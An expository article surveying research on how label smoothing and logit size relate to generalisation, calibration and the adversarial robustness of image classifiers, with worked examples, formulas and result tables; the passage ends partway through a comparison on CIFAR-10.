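# Label smoothing and logit magnitude as explanations of generalisation and adversarial robustness

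## Logits, label smoothing and adversarial examples

An image classifier, usually a neural network, sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest one. Label smoothing changes the training target for a picture of a cat from "certainly a cat" to "very probably a cat", with a little probability given to the other classes. Networks trained this way have smaller logits and often make fewer mistakes on new pictures. Some also appear to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a picture very slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. These observations contributed to a suspicion that large logits are harmful in themselves.

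The suspicion is hard to test because researchers measure logit size in several ways that do not always rise and fall together, and because a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

### One picture through a ten-class classifier

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cat, dog, frog and ship. Suppose that a network receives a photograph of a cat and computes a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes (made-up numbers, rounder than real ones). Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

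pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀))

where zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. In the example exp(5) is about 148.4, exp(3) is about 20.1, and exp(0) is 1, eight times over, for a total of 176.5. Cat gets 84.1%, dog 11.4% and each of the others about 0.6%. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a handy reading of logit differences: the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A lead of 2 therefore makes cat e², or about 7.4, times as probable as dog.

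During training, a loss function measures how wrong such an output is. The usual target is "one-hot", with probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot target is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here the loss is −log 0.841, or 0.17. If the photograph had shown a dog, it would have been 2.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is −0.16 for cat, +0.11 for dog and +0.006 for each of the rest. A training step therefore pushes the cat logit up and all the others down.

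The cat was already winning, so this step widens a lead that was big enough for a correct prediction. Nothing in the loss sets a point at which the widening should stop. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the one-hot loss in terms of the gaps Mᵢ between the correct class's logit and each rival's:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−Mᵢ))

However large a gap is, exp(−M) stays above zero. The loss falls whenever a gap widens and would reach zero only at infinite gaps. Dive into Deep Learning explains that once a single-layer classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its weights by a constant above 1 lowers the loss again without moving the boundaries between classes. The last layer of a deep network is a classifier of this kind. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, deep networks are typically flexible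 enough to fit every training example, so this condition is often met. The gaps grow more slowly as the predicted probabilities approach the target, because the derivative of the loss shrinks.

### What "large logits" can mean

"Logit size" can mean at least four quantities. The maximum logit is the largest logit for a given input. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The range is the difference between the largest and smallest logits. The logit gap is the difference between two particular logits, usually those of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. Two simple operations on the cat example affect these measures differently.

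| Logits | Maximum | Norm | Range | Gap, cat over dog | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 and eight zeros | 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 2 | 84.1% |
| The same, with 10 added to each | 15 | 34.6 | 5 | 2 | 84.1% |
| The same, each multiplied by 2 | 10 | 11.7 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The maximum logit and the norm of the logits can therefore change without affecting the classifier's behaviour. A claim that the maximum logit matters must then be a claim about the differences between logits or about how training sets their common level. In ordinary training, the maximum and the gap between logits do tend to go together. One reason is that the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the ten logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent pushes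 the logits apart without pushing them all upwards.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes, so the predicted class for each input and the overall accuracy stay the same.

The literature uses all of these measures. Fu and colleagues report an interval, roughly −5 to 15 for a network trained on one-hot targets. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) studies the gap, as well as logit squeezing, a method that adds a penalty on the norm of the logits to the training loss. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) examines the maximum logit and the gap between it and the runner-up. The gap can also be defined as the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, which makes it negative when the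 classifier is wrong. If the photograph in the example were really of a dog, the gap would be −2 by this definition and 2 when measured from the largest logit to the runner-up.

### Label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), while building networks for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs. They saw two problems with letting the gaps between logits widen endlessly. First, they argued that a network that learns to give full probability to every training label is not guaranteed to generalise, meaning to do well on data that played no part in its training. Researchers estimate generalisation on a separate test set, and they say that a model overfits when it does much better on the training data than on the test data. Second, the derivative for each logit always lies between −1 and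 1, and Szegedy and colleagues thought that this limit, combined with very large gaps, would make the network slow to adapt. They described the trouble informally as a model that "becomes too confident about its predictions".

Label smoothing takes a share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, where α is the smoothing strength. The correct class then has a target of 1 − α + α/K, and every other class has α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This amounts to keeping the true label with probability 1 − α and otherwise drawing a label uniformly at random from all K classes. The loss becomes 1 − α times the original cross-entropy plus α times a cross-entropy that is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

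The effect shows up when the logits of the cat example grow or shrink together.

| Logits multiplied by | Gap, cat over dog | Probability of cat | Loss, one-hot target | Loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 49.4% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 1.68 |

As the gap between the correct class's logit and the others grows, the loss keeps falling if the target is one-hot, but falls and then rises if the target is smoothed. It rises because each wrong class still has a target probability of 1%, and a very large gap pushes its predicted probability close to zero. The loss is therefore lowest at a finite gap, whose size depends on α and K.

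On ImageNet, Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1, which gives each wrong class a target of 0.0001. Adding label smoothing to their network lowered the top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the first guess is wrong, from 23.1% to 22.8%. The top-5 error, which counts a picture as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the five best guesses, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. These gains were small compared with the next change in the same series, a redesign of one of the network's early layers, which lowered the top-1 error to 21.6%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of logit size, because smoothing changes the targets and therefore everything else the network learns.

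### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a set bound, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The bound is written ε, a letter Szegedy and colleagues also use for smoothing strength. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which means that each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8. A person would still recognise what the picture shows after a change this small.

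The standard way to search for such changes is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. The attack starts from a random point within the bound. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the loss grow. It moves every value a small fixed step in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the bound, and repeats:

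xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ loss))

where η is the step size and Π is the pulling back. Running only one step, from the original picture, gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and bound. It is very low for networks with standard training (training on unaltered pictures only). A CIFAR-10 network that Fu and colleagues trained on one-hot targets classified 95.44% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but none under PGD.

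Adversarial training is the main defence. At each training step, PGD alters a batch of pictures to raise the loss as far as it can within the bound, and the network then learns from the altered pictures with their original labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, with step size 2 and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The resulting network got 87.3% of ordinary test pictures right. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network and the bound were the same in each case, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is reported with it. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a strong attack takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as standard training, so a substitute that needs less would be very useful.

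An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. They had some evidence, because restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around a picture led to losses that clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they had examined networks with standard and with adversarial training, and much of the later dispute is about whether the conjecture also holds for networks trained to have small logits.

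Halving all of a network's logits preserves the predicted class for every input, including every altered picture, so the original network and the copy with halved logits have exactly the same adversarial examples. Small logits alone therefore cannot provide robustness. If training for small logits makes a network more robust, it must do so by changing the decision boundaries. PGD may still perform differently on the original and the copy, because the gradient it follows depends on the scale of the logits.

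### The suspicion and the rival explanations

Shafahi and colleagues credit David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow with first observing, in 2016, that label smoothing improves adversarial robustness. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow proposed it as a replacement for defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another and requires more computation. Logit squeezing followed in 2018. In 2021, Seguin and colleagues wrote in passing that the maximum logit "has long been suspected to play a key role" in generalisation and adversarial robustness, and gave label smoothing as an example. This suspicion is widely shared but is not yet an established finding.

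There are three views on how logit size relates to robustness. The first is that small logits make a classifier robust, because holding them down during training also makes the network less sensitive to changes in the picture, much as adversarial training does with more computation. Sceptics reply that small logits only make the attack fail. They argue that the adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead PGD to them, which is known as gradient masking, and that a better attack will find them. The third view is that robustness depends on the ratio of the logit gap to how fast that gap can change with the input, so it can't be judged from the size of the logits alone. For example, an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 levels cannot close a gap of 2 that shrinks by at most 0.1 per level, but it can close a gap of 8 that it can shrink by 2 per level.

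A separate question about generalisation is whether label smoothing improves accuracy on ordinary test images by limiting the logits or in some other way. Explaining its effect on robustness will not answer this, because accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on adversarial images can move in opposite directions. For example, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with standard training, about eight points more than their adversarially trained network.

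## How label smoothing changes the logits

As the logits for the cat photograph grew, the one-hot loss kept falling, while the smoothed loss fell and then rose. Writing the smoothed loss in terms of the logits shows where it reaches its minimum and how each logit changes as the loss falls to that point.

### The smoothed loss

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's own logit minus a quantity that is the same for every class: log pₖ = zₖ − log Σ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy averages these logarithms, using the target probabilities as weights, and flips the sign. The weights add up to 1, so

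loss = log Σ exp(zⱼ) − (average of the logits, weighted by the target)

With a one-hot target, the weighted average is just the correct class's logit, z_c. With a smoothed target it is (1 − α)z_c + αz̄, where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. Hence

smoothed loss = one-hot cross-entropy + α(z_c − z̄)

*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a modified kind of smoothing, gives the loss in this form. Fu and colleagues write the extra term equivalently as α/K times the sum of the gaps. In the cat example, the mean logit is 0.8 and the cat logit is 4.2 higher, so at α = 0.1 the extra term is 0.42, which raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.59.

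The extra term is linear in the logits, so its gradient is constant. With ten classes and α = 0.1, its derivative is 0.09 for the correct logit and −0.01 for each of the others. The cross-entropy gradient has the opposite sign and shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. The two gradients cancel when that probability reaches 0.91, the smoothed target.

### The best gap

Fu and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the gap Mᵢ between the correct logit and that of wrong class i. Setting the result to zero gives

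exp(−Mᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(−Mⱼ)) = α/K

The left-hand side is the predicted probability of class i. Every wrong class must therefore have the same probability, α/K, which means that all the gaps equal a single number M. Replacing the sum by (K − 1)exp(−M) and solving gives

M = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

The loss is convex in the logits, so this is its minimum. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and α = 0.1, the gap that minimises the loss is log 91, or about 4.5. Raising α to 0.9 shrinks it to 0.75. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and α = 0.1, the gap is 9.1, about twice that for CIFAR-10, because each wrong class has a target a hundred times smaller.

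A real network has to fit thousands of images with one set of weights, so it may not reach this optimum. Fu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different strengths of label smoothing and reported the approximate range of their logits. The last column of the table adds the gap calculated from the formula.

| α | Measured logits | Width of the range | Best gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
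| 0 | −5.00 to 15 | 20 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 | 4.51 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 to 3.5 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| 0.4 | −0.35 to 2.5 | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | −0.25 to 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | −0.14 to 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The measured logit ranges exceed the formula's values by only 3% to 12%. Some excess is expected because the range runs from the lowest logit to the highest, so it includes images on which the network overshoots. The range shrinks most between no smoothing and α = 0.1, where it falls to a quarter of its original width.

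The formula also matches measurements on ImageNet. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares a 50-layer network trained with smoothing of 0.1 against the same network trained without it. For each validation image, it measures the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest. With smoothing, these gaps centre on the theoretical 9.1 and include fewer extreme values. The largest logit may belong to the wrong class, so a gap near 9.1 does not mean that the network classified the image correctly.

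### Two conventions for smoothing strength

*Bag of Tricks* and *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) use a slightly different target, in which the correct class has probability 1 − α′ and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has α′/(K − 1). Multiplying α′ by K/(K − 1) converts it to the α used here.

For ImageNet, the conversion barely changes the strength, from 0.1 to 0.1001. With ten classes, 0.1 becomes 0.111 and the best gap drops from 4.5 to 4.4, which is still minor. The convention matters much more when smoothing is strong. A strength of 0.9 spread over all ten classes gives the correct class a target of 19% and each wrong class 9%. Fu and colleagues' network did best against PGD at this setting. Spreading 0.9 over only the wrong classes gives every class 10%, so the labels carry no information. Comparing robustness results at high strengths therefore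 requires knowing which convention each experiment used.

Goibert and Dohmatob also prove a more general version of the logit formula, which holds however the smoothed share is distributed among the classes. The extra term in the loss is the smoothing strength times the difference between the correct logit and an average of the logits, weighted by how much of the share each class receives. If the whole share goes to the class with the lowest logit, training penalises the distance from the correct logit to the lowest one. If it all goes to the highest-scoring wrong class, training penalises the logit gap.

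### Differences between logits, and their common level

Label smoothing fixes only the differences between logits. In *Bag of Tricks*, the solution for the optimal logits includes an arbitrary constant added to all of them. In practice, the average logit tends to stay near zero because the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero. If the average is exactly zero, the formula gives 4.06 for the correct logit and −0.45 for the others at α = 0.1, and 0.67 and −0.07 at α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues measured ranges close to these values. A smoothed network's maximum logit is therefore low because the gaps between its logits are small.

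Smoothing also draws the wrong-class logits together. In the cat example, dog has a logit of 3 and frog a logit of 0. A training step with one-hot labels lowers both. With α = 0.1, the derivative of the loss is +0.104 for the dog logit and −0.004 for the frog logit, so the step lowers the dog logit and slightly raises the frog logit. At the optimum, both are 4.5 below the cat logit, so the gap between cat and frog narrows from 5 to 4.5 and the gap between cat and dog widens from 2 to 4.5. Smoothing therefore shrinks the large gaps that one-hot training produces but widens gaps that are below the optimum.

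### Logit squeezing and the confidence penalty

Two other methods also restrain the logits, and comparing them with label smoothing helps show which effects are specific to smoothing. Logit squeezing, which Shafahi and colleagues credit to Kannan and colleagues (2018), penalises the norm of the logits and so, unlike smoothing, also limits their average. For fixed differences between the logits, the norm is smallest when they average zero. If a network gave the cat photograph the logits 15, 13 and eight 10s, subtracting 10.8 from each would cut the norm from 34.6 to 5.3 without changing any gap or probability.

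A smaller logit norm does not always mean a smaller gap between the correct logit and its rival. When Shafahi and colleagues added random noise to the training images, squeezing increased the gap, but smoothing did not. Without the noise, squeezing no longer increased it. Squeezing also has no equivalent of the best-gap formula, because Shafahi and colleagues compute the norm over a batch, so the pull on one image's logits depends on the other images in the batch.

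The confidence penalty subtracts β times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* had mentioned entropy as an untried alternative to smoothing, and *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) tried it. The 2017 paper points out that both methods add a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Smoothing adds the divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, and the confidence penalty adds the reverse.

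The order matters for the logits. For the cat photograph, Pereyra and colleagues' gradient formula for the confidence penalty gives a downward pull of 0.38β on the cat logit. If the logits are four times as large, so that the network is almost certain, this pull drops to 0.003β, whereas the pull from smoothing at α = 0.1 is still 0.09. The confidence penalty also raises the dog logit about seven times as strongly as the frog logit, while the extra term in smoothing raises both equally. The confidence penalty should therefore preserve similarities between classes better on the way to the optimum, although the wrong-class logits are again equal at the optimum.

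Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, place label smoothing and the confidence penalty at opposite ends of one family of penalties. They prove that label smoothing is the only member of the family whose penalty becomes infinite when a class gets zero probability. They consider this a drawback for language models, which should be able to give an ungrammatical word zero probability.

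Pereyra and colleagues tested label smoothing and the confidence penalty on top of dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.

| Task and measure (test set) | Dropout | With smoothing | With confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
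| English–German translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech recognition, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

Neither method is better throughout, and several of the differences are small. On CIFAR-10, both methods worked best at a strength of 0.1, which implies very different gaps. For the confidence penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives a best gap of 1/(βp), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is about 10, compared with 4.5 for smoothing. If the networks came near these optima, they reached similar accuracy with gaps that differed by a factor of two. But Pereyra and colleagues did not report the gaps, and dropout may have kept the networks away from the optima. The gains also depended on the training set-up. With data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the confidence penalty brought no improvement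 on CIFAR-10.

Meister and colleagues provide firmer evidence, because they tuned the strength of each penalty more finely and measured the resulting entropy. On a small German–English translation task, a model trained without a penalty scored 35.7 BLEU. The score was 36.9 with smoothing at the usual 0.1, 37.2 with tuned smoothing and 37.5 with a tuned confidence penalty. The average entropy of the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 with tuned smoothing and 0.81 with the confidence penalty. Although these two models scored similarly at very different entropies, Meister and colleagues found a strong link between entropy and translation quality, with quality rising to a peak and then falling as entropy increased. They concluded that softer predictions help and that smoothing is just one way to get them.

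### Clusters around class templates

So far the logits have been ten free numbers, but a network computes them from its second-to-last layer. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examine what smoothing does to that layer. Its output for an image is a list of numbers x, the activations. The last layer holds a list of weights wₖ for each class, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. The logit of class k is the product of x and wₖ, multiplied entry by entry and summed. The squared distance between the image and the template is

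‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2zₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class and drops out of the softmax, and the last is usually about the same for all templates, so a larger logit means that the image lies closer to the template. A logit gap of 4.5 means that the squared distance to the wrong template exceeds the squared distance to the correct one by 9. Because the target gap is the same for every wrong class, label smoothing trains the network to place each image near its own template and equally far from all the others.

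To see whether this happens, Müller and colleagues took three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through their templates. They did this for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Images of a class formed broad clusters after training with one-hot targets, and tight clusters arranged in a regular triangle after training with smoothing. One-hot training on CIFAR-100 also produced much larger projections. The theory of neural collapse, which describes such clustering late in training, later made this pattern precise.

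Similar classes make the effect easier to see. Müller and colleagues plotted images of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a fish. With one-hot training, the two poodle classes sat side by side, and there was a continuous transition between them and the tench, so the plot showed how much a given poodle resembled a tench. With label smoothing, the poodle images formed an arc, because each had to be equally far from the templates of the other classes, and nearly all of that information disappeared.

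The equidistant arrangement requires nearly as many dimensions as there are classes. Image networks usually have enough, but the translation model that Müller and colleagues studied had only 512 dimensions for about 30,000 possible tokens. It therefore could not reach the exact optimum, though its clusters still tightened.

Label smoothing tightened the clusters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but accuracy rose only on CIFAR-100. At α = 0.1, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, fell from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

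### Calibration and distillation

Smoothing had a larger effect on calibration. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Müller and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by a single number, T.

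| Task | One-hot training | One-hot, then temperature scaling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Temperature scaling changes only the size of the logits and leaves the clusters intact. It improved calibration at least as much as smoothing on all three tasks, so shrinking the logits is enough to explain the better calibration. It does not fully explain the better translations, because adjusting the temperature of the one-hot model raised its BLEU score slightly, but never to the level of the smoothed model. The smoothed model scored higher even though it gave the correct next word a lower probability on average.

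Label smoothing also improves calibration in recent language models. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, with and without smoothing at 0.1. They then tested the models on exam questions in dozens of languages. Smoothing lowered the calibration error in all twelve comparisons. The largest drop was from 0.317 to 0.044, in a model whose accuracy changed only from 37.2% to 37.0%.

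Training the teacher with label smoothing harmed distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues trained a teacher with one-hot targets and dropout. Its error rate was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing improved the teacher up to α = 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of teachers trained with one-hot targets did better than both groups.

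Müller and colleagues argue that smoothed teachers are worse for distillation because smoothing equalises the wrong-class logits. The outputs of a one-hot teacher can indicate that one cat photograph resembles a dog and another a frog, which a student cannot learn from the labels. A smoothed teacher gives nearly the same output for both. To measure how much information is lost, they took 600 training images of aeroplanes and dogs and estimated how much the difference between the two logits revealed about which image the network was given. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was just above log 2, the value for a network whose output reveals only the class. The harm may depend on how the student is trained, since Zhou and colleagues cite later work by Chandrasegaran and colleagues in which smoothed teachers helped when the distillation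 temperature was low.

Smoothing thus changes the size of the logits, the gaps between them and the clustering of the images all at once. If a smoothed network is more accurate or harder to attack, that alone does not show which change is responsible. Separating them requires methods that change one and leave the others alone, as temperature scaling does for size. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) offer another such method in *The Devil is in the Margin*. They object that smoothing keeps pulling the logits together even when the gaps are already moderate, and replace it with a penalty that applies only where a logit falls more than a set margin below the largest one. Within that margin the wrong-class logits can differ freely, so the logit for dog can stay above the one for frog. On image and text benchmarks their networks were better calibrated than smoothed ones and about as accurate,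 which suggests that calibration requires limiting the gaps but not making the wrong-class logits equal.

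## The case that small logits make a classifier robust

Several groups have argued that limiting the size of the logits during training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input, and that a small change to the loss could therefore replace much of adversarial training.

### From soft labels to logit squeezing

The case began in 2016, when Warde-Farley and Goodfellow proposed replacing defensive distillation with label smoothing, which needs no second network. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow described label smoothing's benefit as "a small amount of robustness" and looked for a stronger defence.

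Kannan and colleagues came upon logit squeezing while testing logit pairing, which penalises the squared difference between the logits of two pictures. In adversarial logit pairing, the two are a training picture and an adversarial version of it, and the penalty is added to ordinary adversarial training. As a control, they paired unaltered pictures at random, so that the two usually belonged to different classes. To their surprise, this also produced high robustness on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Training can lower the penalty by making all the logits smaller, and they suspected that this explained the robustness, so they tried penalising the norm of the logits directly.

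On MNIST, the squeezed network classified 86.4% of the altered digits correctly under a 40-step PGD attack with a bound of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An adversarially trained network classified 93.2% correctly. On SVHN, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 39.1% with random pairing and 44.4% with adversarial training. The best of these results relied on adding Gaussian noise, a small random change to every pixel, to the training pictures. With the noise alone, accuracy under PGD on MNIST was about 25%.

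The result that attracted the most attention came from ImageNet, where no defence had yet withstood multi-step attacks. The best earlier network kept 1.5% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training with PGD raised this to 3.9%, and adversarial logit pairing raised it to 27.9%. These figures are the lowest accuracies across attacks with up to ten steps and perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacks were targeted, so each had to make the network predict one particular wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

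The ImageNet figure only indirectly supports small logits, because the network was also trained on adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues credited the pairing rather than small logits. They argued that pairing teaches the network that an altered picture resembles its original, whereas adversarial training teaches only that the two share a label. Label smoothing alone gave 1.6% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 30.2% for the same network with adversarial logit pairing. Most of the ImageNet robustness also disappeared in later tests with more attack steps.

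### The smallest successful perturbation

Shafahi and colleagues gave the view a firmer basis by examining how adversarial training works. They started from a simple estimate of how much an attacker must change a picture. Take the cat photograph, with dog as the nearest rival. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the cat logit minus the gradient of the dog logit, for colour value i. It measures how fast the gap between the two logits changes as that value changes. If the network is roughly linear near the picture, a change δ gives

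new gap ≈ old gap + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The attacker closes the gap fastest by moving every value by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of gᵢ, which shrinks the gap by ε Σ|gᵢ|. The prediction changes once this exceeds the original gap, so

smallest successful ε ≈ (z_cat − z_dog) / Σ|gᵢ|

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. A logit gap of 8 that shrinks by 2 per colour level closes after 4 levels, while a gap of 2 that shrinks by 0.1 per level closes after 20. With several rival classes, the smallest ratio is the one that matters.

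To test the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues computed the ratio for every test image and calculated the share of images for which it exceeded the bound. They compared this share with the accuracy they measured under two attacks, one on the cross-entropy and one, following Carlini and Wagner, on the logit gap.

| Network | Bound | Accuracy, attack on cross-entropy | Accuracy, attack on logit gap | Estimate |
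|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.3 | 7.05% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 95.25% | 95.41% | 56.73% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 13.33% | 10.64% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 56.22% | 55.57% | 54.97% |

For the adversarially trained networks, the estimate is within about a point on CIFAR-10 and nearly 40 points too low on MNIST. A linear approximation should work better on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation bound is a tenth as large. But the CIFAR-10 estimate matches accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack for which the formula is exact on a linear network. Twenty-step PGD lowers the same network's accuracy to 45.8%, about nine points below the estimate. The formula explains well what robustness depends on, but it predicts accuracy under a strong attack poorly.

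### Adversarial training also shrinks the logits

The formula allows three ways of making a network more robust: widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning the gradients of different classes. When the gradients are aligned, an attacker who lowers the cat logit also lowers the dog logit. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 narrowed the logit gaps but shrank the gradients far more, so the ratio of gap to gradient rose. The logits also became smaller, and stronger attacks during training shrank them further.

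Adversarial training seemed unable to shrink the gradients without also narrowing the logit gap, so Shafahi and colleagues suspected an inherent link between the two. If there is such a link, it might also work in reverse, so that forcing the logits or their gaps to be small would shrink the gradients. Label smoothing would imitate the narrower gaps of an adversarially trained network, and logit squeezing its smaller logits.

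This observation does not show that small logits cause robustness. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the narrow gaps to the difficulty of the task: a network makes more mistakes on adversarial examples, and less confident predictions then give a lower cross-entropy loss. If so, small logits are a by-product of adversarial training and need not contribute to its success. Testing whether they do requires shrinking the logits without training on adversarial examples.

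### Why the method needed noise

The first such test, on MNIST, failed. Label smoothing shrank the gradients, but it shrank the logit gap at least as much, and the estimated robustness dropped slightly. Measured accuracy under 40-step PGD was zero. The result changed completely when Shafahi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 40-step PGD |
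|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 99.1–99.2% | 11.2–11.8% |
| Smoothing (α = 0.2), no noise | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing (α = 0.2) and noise | 99.2% | 76.8% |
| Squeezing, no noise | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Squeezing and noise | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Noise and smoothing together improved robustness by far more than the sum of their separate effects. The squeezed network without noise is a poor comparison because it had not learned to classify clean digits well. The smoothed network did not have this problem. Shafahi and colleagues admit that such penalties can reduce robustness when used alone.

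Their explanation is that smoothing and squeezing control the logits only at the training pictures, while adversarial examples lie near them. Adding noise extends this control to the area around each picture. The finite targets of label smoothing may help because a network can give a picture and all its noisy copies the same moderate logits, and a function that is nearly constant throughout a region has small gradients there. With one-hot targets, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between logits widen, so no finite logits minimise it.

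The gradients became smaller and better aligned in the smoothed networks with noise, but mainly smaller in the squeezed networks. Shafahi and colleagues also found that adversarial training left about 400 of the 1,024 units in the MNIST network's second-to-last layer almost inactive, as did smoothing or squeezing with noise. They suggest that in all three cases the network learns to ignore features that an attacker could exploit.

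On CIFAR-10, the combination appeared to outperform adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues used either very strong smoothing (α = 0.95) or squeezing, and compared their networks with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation on the 0-to-255 scale.

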